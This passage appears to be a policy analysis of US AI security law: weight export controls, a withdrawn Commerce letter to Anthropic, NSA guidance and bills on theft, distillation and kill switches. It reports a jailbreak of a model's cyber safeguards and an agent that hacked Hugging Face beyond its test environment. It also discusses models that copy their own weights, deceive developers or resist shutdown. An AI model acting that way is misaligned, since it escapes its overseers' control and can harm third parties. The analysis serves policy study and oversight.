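The control on exporting weights was part of the AI diffusion rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). In its official summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its expanded controls were necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

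On May 13, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, gives the department's reasons. The department considered the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted to keep the United States dominant in AI. That is also a national security argument of a kind. Both administrations claimed to be defending American strength, but they reached opposite conclusions about the rule.

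The department took much longer to repeal the rule than to stop enforcing it. In January 2026 it told GAO that the press release had only begun the process of repealing the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the department sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13. In May, GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Congress could then have used a special fast procedure to overturn the announcement.

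The department formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the export category for model weights. The control on exporting weights had therefore been legally valid for 18 months without anyone having to obey it.

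The rest of that November document is the best evidence that a security rationale doesn't make a rule last. In the same rule that deleted the control on model weights, the department tightened the controls on AI chips, citing the same adversary. Data centers abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now need licenses for their chips, and five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, face license requirements. The department justified the tighter chip controls partly by the danger of "algorithmic theft".

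Morrison Foerster describes the chip controls as having grown since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". They began before the diffusion rule, and chip makers and their customers had already rearranged their sales around them. The weights control had no such history. It was also bundled with a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that industry and allied governments had protested, and it may have been dropped mainly because of that scheme. This is therefore weak evidence about how a separate rule on weights would have fared.

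### The letter to Anthropic

Thirteen months after it called the diffusion rule too burdensome, the Commerce Department imposed a much broader control on a single company. On June 12, 2026, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the license requirement covered any access by a foreign person to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

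The letter concerned use of the models, not theft of their weights. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a reported way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic described the method as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Because the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, it switched off both models for everyone.

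The control then came apart in stages:

1. On June 15 Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials to negotiate.
2. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 export control law, and what would lead it to lift the requirement.
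3. On June 26 a second letter exempted some trusted American organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5.
4. Around the end of June, after about two and a half weeks, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

Lutnick based the withdrawal on his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he acted after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. On this account, the withdrawn letter worked as a bargaining tool, and its short duration was a success for the department, which got commitments from a developer without writing a regulation.

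The legal basis was weak, which may also have encouraged a quick settlement. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but its withdrawal probably left the court little to decide.

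In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the episode before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also questioned whether Congress should pay for more enforcement before examining the bureau's policies. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

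Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they avoid the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but the threat of another letter remains. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argued early on that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, private orders to individual companies may be its only tool.

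### Four older mandates

Congress passed the four older laws discussed here with wide support and on national security grounds, but what happened to them afterward varied considerably.

Section 889 of the defense act for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese firms, and from contracting with companies that use such equipment. The House passed the act by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, though the votes covered the whole defense bill. The purchasing ban took effect in August 2019 and the contracting ban a year later. In June 2019, the White House budget office asked Congress to delay the contracting ban, which contractors disliked, but Congress did not. Huawei sued and lost. Section 889 has lasted through two changes of president, with limited waivers.

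In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement. Trump then eased the penalty as part of his dealings with China, and the department lifted the supplier ban in July in return for a large fine and outside monitoring. The Senate voted to restore the penalty in the defense bill, but negotiators dropped that provision and kept the procurement ban. Both bans addressed the same threat from the same company, but only the supplier ban, which the department could lift alone, ended.

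Trump first tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020. Courts blocked him, and Biden revoked the orders in 2021. In April 2024, as part of a foreign aid package, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting. The House had approved an early version as a separate bill by 352 votes to 65. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale.

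Trump had changed his mind by then. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. He ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and renewed the order several times over the following year. In January 2026 TikTok announced that a group of mostly American and allied investors had taken over its American business. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. The law remains in force, and it produced a sale. The president judged that the arrangement cuts the ties to ByteDance as the law demands, but critics doubt that it does.

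The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, created in 2006, are the closest precedent for a general duty to protect model weights. Plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. About 3,200 sites that the department judged high-risk had to write security plans that met federal standards, and inspectors checked them. Companies chose their own methods, much as AI developers could under the draft Great American AI Act.

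The program had an expiry date from the start, and Congress extended it repeatedly. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, which the chemical industry supported. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to passing it without a full debate, and the program lapsed on July 28. Inspections stopped, and plants could no longer check workers' names against the government's terrorist watch list. Congress appears not to have revived the program since.

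The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberthreats with each other or with the government. The Senate passed its version by 74 votes to 21. The law costs companies nothing, and business groups have lobbied hard to keep it. It expired after ten years, on September 30, 2025, when Congress failed to agree on government funding. Congress revived it in November, but it expired again on January 30, 2026. A spending law in early February extended it to September 30, 2026, and it is unclear whether Congress has extended it further. Paul, who by 2025 chaired the responsible Senate committee, wanted changes before any long renewal.

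The antitrust bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would give AI developers similar legal protection, so its sponsors have good reason to look at this history before accepting an expiry date.

### Security rules that China can bargain over

Measures against China have a particular weakness, because the government can suspend them as part of a trade deal with China. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed foreign companies to the firms they own, took effect on September 29, 2025. The department suspended it six weeks later, on November 10. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that the Trump administration had promised the suspension in a trade deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended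 the suspension to January 10, 2027.

Beijing will make concessions to remove a rule that hurts Chinese companies, which gives an American president a reason to trade it away. ZTE's penalty ended in a similar way. The distillation bills would create such rules, since both H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act rely on the Entity List, the export blacklist. As of July, according to CSIS figures quoted by S&P Global, the Bureau of Industry and Security had added nobody to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Mandatory listings, if the BLADE Act does require them, would be harder to trade away.

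A duty on American developers to secure their weights is much less exposed to this risk. China would gain if American security were weaker, but it could hardly ask for that openly in trade talks. The duty is more vulnerable to domestic opposition, since the people it burdens are Americans who can vote, donate and lobby.

### Frame or design

| Measure | Tool | Vote | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
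| Weight security reports (2023) | Executive order | None | Developers of the largest models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Export control on weights (2025) | Agency rule | None | Developers | Commerce dropped it in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule (2025) | Agency rule | None | Exporters and foreign firms | Commerce suspended it after six weeks |
| Letter to Anthropic (2026) | Private license order | None | Anthropic and its customers | Commerce withdrew it after about two and a half weeks |
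| Chemical plant program (2006) | Law with an expiry date | 409–1 in the House for the 2023 extension | About 3,200 plants | It lapsed in July 2023 |
| Information-sharing law (2015) | Law with an expiry date | 74–21 in the Senate | Nobody | It lapsed in September 2025 and January 2026; Congress revived it both times |
| Huawei ban (2018) | Permanent law, contract condition | 359–54 and 87–10, on a larger bill | Federal contractors | In force |
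| TikTok law (2024) | Permanent law | 352–65 in the House, on an early version | ByteDance | Trump delayed it for a year; a partial sale followed |

Officials or lawmakers justified all eight measures on national security grounds, so that justification cannot explain why only some lasted. The measures' design explains more, especially how many people have to agree before a rule ends. One president can cancel an executive order, and one department can withdraw a rule or a letter. A law with an expiry date ends unless Congress acts, and a single determined senator can make that very difficult. Ending the Huawei ban would require both chambers and the president to agree, or Congress to override a veto.

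The TikTok law shows that a permanent statute isn't enough when only the president can enforce it. The Huawei ban is sturdier because contractors must state whether they use the banned equipment, and under the False Claims Act a private whistleblower can sue a company that lies to the government to get paid. Companies therefore have a reason to comply even when an administration loses interest. A weight security mandate could copy this by requiring signed declarations or independent audits.

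Industry support, which Patashnik's theory stresses, did less than expected to keep these rules in place. The chemical industry had spent years and a good deal of money on its security plans, and its lobbyists asked Congress to keep the program. Companies also wanted the information-sharing law renewed. But they could manage without either one, since a chemical plant, for example, can keep its fences and cameras when the federal rule lapses. The chip controls fit the theory better because companies had built their sales around them, though many of those companies would have welcomed their removal.

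The national security frame probably helped these measures pass by large margins. It also helped the TikTok law in court, where the Supreme Court deferred to Congress's judgment about China and upheld the law. But a president can still decline to enforce a rule. The frame may even make that easier, because the president can claim to know better what national security requires, as Trump did with TikTok.

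These eight cases are weak evidence for a general law of politics. They are well-known episodes, not a random sample, and rules that lapse or get reversed attract more attention than rules that continue. The executive measures were also young, had not been voted on by a legislature and had few companies depending on them. Because these features tended to occur together, the cases cannot show which mattered most.

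Another difficulty is that Trump or his appointees account for five of the eight. They ended, suspended or delayed the reporting duty, the control on weights, the Affiliates Rule, the letter to Anthropic and the TikTok law. Executive rules may be fragile under any president, or Trump may be unusually willing to reverse them, including his own. Biden's record partly supports both views. He revoked Trump's TikTok orders, but he kept the Huawei ban and built on Trump's restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

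A fair test of whether national security framing helps rules last would also need comparable rules justified on other grounds. The only ones here are the safety testing rules in Biden's order, which ended at the same time as the weight security requirement.

### What Section 1513 could show after 2026

The security requirements for Pentagon AI contractors in Section 1513 will be a better test, because they combine features that worked with features that failed. Like the Huawei ban, they rest on a statute and work through contracts. But the Huawei ban had fixed starting dates one and two years after it became law, and Section 1513 has none for contractors. It also tells the Secretary of Defense to weigh security against speed, so he can weaken the requirements without violating the law.

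The cybersecurity certification scheme for defense contractors, which Congress told the department to build on, survived two changes of president but took about six years to reach contracts. The Pentagon announced it in 2019, reworked it under Biden, and began putting it into contracts in November 2025, after Trump had returned to office. At that pace, Section 1513 would bind contractors around the end of 2031.

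The first signs to look for in 2027 are a published framework and a proposed change to the procurement rules. If neither appears, the Secretary's discretion will have mattered more than the threat from China, whatever the sponsors intended. If both appear, the next sign is contractor spending. Contractors that build separate secure facilities for Pentagon models, rather than complying only on paper, would have a stake in the rule before January 2029, and a new administration would find it harder to drop.

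A rule's survival alone would not show that the national security framing was responsible, because permanent laws usually survive. Stronger evidence would be a public fight in which contractors asked for relief and Congress refused because of Chinese espionage.

The fiscal 2026 act also allows a comparison that the older cases don't. Alongside Section 1513, it includes a section on assessing the department's AI models and another on how humans can override advanced systems. All three bind the department, but only Section 1513 is mainly about theft and tampering. If the department carries out Section 1513 and neglects the other two, the security rationale probably helped. The comparison would still be imperfect, because contractors will pay for much of Section 1513, while the department has to do the work for the other two itself.

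## Which threats the legislation covers and which it leaves out

Critics suspect that laws written against foreign spies are too narrow, and comparing the wording of bills is one way to check. The proposal for an NSA "playbook" that House members introduced in June 2025 was considerably broader than the provision Congress enacted that December, but it is harder to say whether the focus on foreign states caused the change.

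### How the playbook shrank

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919, 2025) would have directed the NSA to write strategies against theft by "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors", which would have included rich criminal groups. The bill defined theft as any unauthorized acquisition or copying of a model, its weights or the core ideas behind it, whether by hackers, by insiders or by exploiting a public interface. The last of these probably covers distillation.

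The bill applied to AI so capable that its theft would pose a grave threat to national security, such as systems that match or exceed human experts in areas like cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion, autonomy and self-improvement. AI safety researchers worry about the same abilities, but the bill's list described what would make a stolen model dangerous. The bill covered only theft by well-resourced outside actors, so it would not have covered a model that copied itself.

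The most ambitious part would have required the NSA to identify which levels of security, if any, needed substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. The NSA would also have described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government facility, with personnel vetting and security clearances. The sponsors added that asking about the government's role did not authorize any regulation.

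The Senate companion, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), followed in November. It kept the broad definitions but left out the questions about the government's role. Section 6601 of the defense act, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), is much shorter than either bill.

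| | H.R. 3919 (June 2025) | S. 3202 (November 2025) | Section 6601 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries |
| List of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions model weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions insider threats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage and the supply chain | No | Yes | Yes |
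| Government's role in building advanced AI | Yes | No | No |
| Consulting AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

The law is broader than H.R. 3919 in two respects. Section 6601 covers sabotage, such as a foreign service poisoning a model's training data, which the House bill would not have covered because nothing is stolen. The NSA can also write advice about any advanced AI, because Congress dropped the grave-threat threshold.

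Leaving out criminals probably matters little, because defenses that stop most operations by a leading state service would also stop a gang. Leaving out people and models that already have inside access matters more. Counterintelligence vetting looks for foreign contacts and would not find an employee who wants to publish the weights on principle. A model that already has access to its developer's systems does not need a stolen password.

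Neither the bill nor the law puts any duty on developers, so the difference between them affects only the NSA's advice.

### Where the wording came from

Section 6601 combines material from the House and the Senate. Its legal form matches Section 607 of the Senate's July 2025 intelligence bill, reproduced on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor (*Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). Section 607 would have added one new function and a subsection of details to an existing law on the NSA's AI Security Center, and Section 6601 amends the same law at the same point. The Senate's new function did not concern theft, however. *Senate Report 119-51* describes it as a research test bed for work on AI security with AI companies and researchers.

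The topic of theft came from the House. Section 411 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which the House Intelligence Committee reported on November 28, repeats H.R. 3919 almost word for word but gives the NSA more time and adds consultation with other agencies.

The law's language on sabotage and supply chains closely matches S. 3202. One sentence directs the NSA to identify parts of the AI supply chain that would "contribute to progress made" by adversaries, a phrase from H.R. 3919, or would let them compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems, a phrase from S. 3202. The law therefore derives from both bills. Who borrowed from whom in the Senate is less certain, because Todd Young and Mark Kelly, who sponsored S. 3202, sit on the committee that negotiated the law. Their bill and the final text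 could both come from an earlier draft.

The intelligence bill became Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* attributes the final text to negotiations between the two chambers' intelligence committees. It discusses drones near the border and tracking the performance of AI tools at length, but does not explain the changes to the playbook. The committees also wrote a classified annex, so the public may never learn the reason for those changes.

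Ordinary compromise explains most of the changes, because both chambers gave something up. The House lost its questions about the government's role, its reports to Congress and its mandatory consultation with developers. The Senate's subsidized test bed was reduced to letting the NSA offer computing resources to its partners. Almost everything that survived either costs little or is optional, which is common when negotiators must finish a very large bill by year's end.

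Compromise is a weaker explanation for the shorter list of attackers. H.R. 3919, Section 411 and S. 3202 all included "other highly resourced actors", so the negotiators removed words that were in both chambers' playbook texts. The negotiators may have been thinking mainly of foreign states. The sponsors described the bill that way, and FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* quotes Young on foreign adversaries racing to steal American systems. But the sponsors also promoted the wider text in these terms, so this framing did not require a narrower one.

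The list may have shrunk for more mundane reasons. "Threat actors" was a defined term in the bills, and negotiators who cut the definitions to save space would have needed a phrase that was clear without one. The NSA's role may also have mattered, because the agency collects intelligence on foreign targets and leaves most criminals to the FBI. If the NSA's role is why the list shrank, the national security framing narrowed the law indirectly, by bringing the bill to the intelligence committees, which gave the work to an intelligence agency.

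The NSA's advice may still be broad, since Section 6601 does not stop the agency from discussing criminals or careless employees. According to FedScoop, the NSA had already published general advice on deploying AI systems securely, and had worked with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA on guidance for protecting training data. Congress set no deadline for the new guidance, and it is unclear whether the NSA has published it.

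### Two wider proposals in the defense debate

On June 2, 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report certain incidents. The definition begins with the theft or unauthorized copying of weights, and expressly includes cases in which "a model autonomously attempts" to copy its own weights out or break into the systems that hold them. Other reportable incidents include:

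- attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information, including through recruited staff or hidden affiliations;
- tampering with training data, safety filters or monitoring systems;
- concerning behavior by a model that the Pentagon did not know about, such as deception, evading safeguards or a large gain in hacking ability.

S. 4656 would require contractors to report theft, foreign infiltration or tampering within 72 hours, and concerning behavior within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The contractors' reporting duty would apply to any model they develop, including models they do not sell to the Pentagon. This makes the bill broader than Section 1513, whose security standards a company could meet for its Pentagon system alone. However, S. 4656 would not require contractors to strengthen their security.

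Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, took a different approach in an amendment that he filed in June to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill. The text from the House Rules Committee would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information about AI security risks. It lists six such risks:

1. AI that substantially helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
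2. AI that disrupts critical infrastructure.
3. AI that escapes oversight, for instance by deceiving its developer or resisting shutdown.
4. AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of the first three.
5. Theft, development or use of AI by China or another listed adversary in a way that seriously threatens national security.
6. Weak security that allows theft, distillation or tampering, if it could lead to any of the first four or would benefit a listed adversary.

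The amendment, which a Republican proposed as part of a defense bill, would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the training and release of a model if they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Preventing Chinese theft would hardly require such a clause, so the amendment seems to address other risks as well. But it would only permit these agreements, not require them, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

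Latta helps to lead the House version of the antitrust bill from Senators Banks and Schiff. That version is probably H.R. 9914, which was introduced on July 23 and sent to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026).

### Two sets of rules written without China

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan explaining how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by anyone inside or outside the company. The plan must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

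The law is weaker on reporting. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign government and not have to report it to the state until someone was hurt. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June, would require companies to report any unauthorized access to weights within 15 days.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets, supports this general approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". This suggests that rules can attract some support on the right without mentioning an enemy.

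The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to state which attackers their defenses should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers they expect. The code does not name states, so they fall under the last category, whereas Section 6601 names only states.

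The code also treats a model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider. Signatories must run their models in isolated environments to make this harder, and must report a serious breach, including a model copying itself out, within five days. The code shows that drafters can cover spies, thieves and escaping models in a single set of security rules without settling whether spies or models are the greater danger.

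### Six ways to lose control of one model

Suppose a company has finished a powerful model and not yet released it. It could lose control of the model in at least six ways:

- A foreign intelligence service breaks into its servers.
- An employee copies the weights for that service.
- A criminal gang steals them to sell.
- An employee who believes everyone should have the model publishes them.
- The model copies itself to rented computers.
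- An executive secretly uses the model to break into a rival's network. Nothing leaves the building.

The table gives a plain reading of which texts reach each case. Some of the entries are a matter of judgment.

| Text and tool | State hacker | Recruited insider | Criminal gang | Employee who publishes | Model that copies itself | Executive's misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3919: NSA advice (bill) | Yes | Yes | If well resourced | No | No | No |
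| Section 6601: NSA advice (law) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Section 1513: standards for Pentagon contractors (law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| S. 4656: reports by Pentagon contractors (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latta amendment: antitrust protection (proposal) | Yes | Yes | If other listed risks follow | If other listed risks follow | Yes | Only for some harms |
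| SB 53: company safety plans (California law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| EU code: company security measures (voluntary) | If expected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

H.R. 8283, the House sanctions bill, would have "no" in every column, because it covers distillation and not the copying of weights.

The critics are right that Section 6601 covers only the two cases that involve a foreign state. But Section 1513 of the same defense act covers theft and insider threats regardless of who is behind them. Congress passed both sections with the same talk of adversaries, so that framing does not narrow every law it accompanies. The type of legal tool seems to affect coverage more. A contract standard describes what to protect, so the thief's identity hardly matters, while advice from an intelligence agency starts with who the enemy is.

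A text that covers more threats may also protect less than a narrower one. The Latta amendment covers nearly everything in the table, but a company could ignore it. Section 1513 binds only Pentagon contractors, and its requirements still have no start date. SB 53 is the only American text in the table that already puts a general duty on large developers, and each developer writes its own plan.

None of the legislative texts adequately addresses an executive who misuses a model they have permission to use. Security rules usually depend on whether access was authorized, and the executive's access is. Stronger security could even worsen this threat, because limiting access to a few trusted people leaves fewer colleagues who might notice the misuse and report it.

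SB 53 covers internal use and protects whistleblowers, but only where the risk is catastrophic. A better rule would apply the same controls to everyone, including the chief executive. It could require two people to approve any use of an unreleased model without its safeguards, and require the company to send the records to an outside auditor. These controls would also stop a spy, so a law aimed at China could include them without changing its stated purpose.

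### The Hugging Face incident and the kill switch bill

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been running an internal test "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The testers had told the models to hack, but the models did so outside the environment they were supposed to stay in.

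None of the laws and bills on Chinese theft would have applied, because this was a failure of containment and not a theft. S. 4656 covers unauthorized action by a model, so it probably would have applied if OpenAI was supplying a frontier model to the Pentagon. The company would then have had seven days to report the incident.

On July 23, days after the announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents are covered. A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could be fined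 up to $20 million a day.

A kill switch probably would not have prevented the break-in. As far as OpenAI's account shows, its own staff were running the models and could have turned them off. The difficulty was keeping the models contained and noticing in time. The bill would help more if a company refused to stop a dangerous model or had built no way to do so.

A kill switch also works only on copies the developer controls. If a model has copied itself to a server abroad, or a thief has taken the weights, the company can shut down its own copy, but the other copy will keep running. Anyone who wants a reliable off switch should therefore want strong weight security too, whoever the likely thief is.

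Unlike most of the theft bills, the kill switch bill would put a costly duty on American developers, but it still attracted a Republican, Moran, who said that AI should keep advancing and that people must keep the ability to control it. The bill relies on security agencies but does not depend on a foreign enemy. That is a reason to distinguish treating AI as a national security matter, which can cover many dangers, from presenting it as a contest with China.

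### Incidents and framing

Congress had begun to discuss a wider range of threats before the break-in that appears to have prompted the kill switch bill. Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 in June, six weeks before the break-in became public, and Latta filed his amendment the same month. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, also filed an amendment that month, which would have had the Pentagon review "catastrophic" risks from its own use of AI, according to a text from the House Rules Committee. The break-in cannot have caused these proposals, but the experience of testing stronger models earlier in the year or the work of safety groups may have.

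The incident seems to have changed what some lawmakers asked for. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original backers, wanted to add language on containing AI models because of the incident. It is unclear whether the revised bill includes that language.

Congress responded to two events in July. After the Hugging Face break-in, two House members proposed a kill switch. After a White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, six senators backed the BLADE Act. Each bill covered little beyond the event that preceded it. This suggests that lawmakers legislate in response to the latest alarming story and frame the issue around it. That would also help explain why there is no federal mandate for weight security, since no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights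 has given Congress a reason to hurry.

But the same events partly support the critics. The BLADE Act's sponsors introduced it about two weeks after the kill switch bill, when Congress already knew about the break-in, and they still limited it to foreign distillers. The AI Cyber Defense Act of October had the same limit. The incident led to broader new bills about control, while the bills about China stayed as narrow as before. The national security framing could be one reason. Another is that distillation by Chinese companies is a real and separate problem that deserves its own bill.

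### Do narrow laws replace wider ones?

A narrow law could prevent wider ones, for example by forbidding wider rules or by letting lawmakers feel that they have dealt with the issue.

Congress came closest to blocking wider rules in late 2025, when Trump and leading Republicans wanted to add a block on state AI laws to the defense act that contained Section 6601. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, negotiators left it out after strong resistance from both parties. Had they kept it, the act that provided for NSA advice could also have weakened SB 53, which covers more of the threats in the table than any federal law. This risk arose because the defense bill could carry other provisions. Section 6601 itself does not prevent other rules.

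There is a little evidence that sponsors of narrow bills don't go on to support broader ones. None of the six main sponsors of the playbook bills is a named backer of the main general bills on frontier AI, though their committee assignments may explain that. Adam Schiff is a counterexample, because he sponsored the antitrust bill and then wrote the MONITOR Act.

There is also little sign that the narrow law led to the wider proposals. Section 6601 came before S. 4656, the Latta amendment and the kill switch bill, but H.R. 3919 was already wider six months before Section 6601 passed. Coverage did not grow steadily; it was fairly wide in June 2025, narrow in December and wider again the next June. The simplest reading is that members propose wide bills and negotiators remove whatever is costly or disputed before a bill passes.

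If that is right, critics should worry less about how sponsors talk when they introduce a bill and more about the final weeks of negotiation, when advocates could ask for specific wording. Replacing "nation-state adversaries" with "any unauthorized person or AI system" would not add to any developer's duties, so a refusal would be good evidence that the focus on foreign states was deliberate.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

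The drafts that the two intelligence committees exchanged in late 2025 would show who removed the phrase "other highly resourced actors", and perhaps why. Staff could also explain the change in interviews. This evidence would settle the history of Section 6601, but not the general question.

To test whether a focus on China narrows bills, researchers could list every federal bill on AI security since 2023 and record how many of the six cases in the table each one covers, whether its sponsors presented it mainly as a defense against China, and when they introduced it. They could then compare bills from before and after the July 2026 break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bills about China covered two cases on average in both periods, while other bills went from three to five. That would suggest that the framing keeps bills narrow even when events give Congress reason to broaden them.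 If the average rose by two in both groups, that would suggest that incidents broaden bills regardless of framing.

Such a study could mislead because sponsors choose their frame. A member who cares only about espionage will talk about China and write a narrow bill, but the bill won't be narrow because of the talk. There are also few bills, and many copy each other. The study would be more convincing if it followed the same members over time, or successive versions of the same bill, such as H.R. 3919.

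The clearest evidence would be if a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee leaked a frontier model and Congress responded with a law that covered only nation-states. That would be hard to explain without the national security framing. If Congress instead wrote a law against theft by anyone, the critics' fear would look exaggerated.

The fiscal 2027 defense bill offers an earlier but weaker test of the critics' account. Members filed proposals for it on Chinese distillation, antitrust protection for a wide list of risks, and a review of catastrophic dangers. If negotiators keep only the provisions about China, that will fit the critics' account. The burden on developers could not easily explain the choice, because the antitrust protection would require nothing of them and the review would only give the Pentagon more work.
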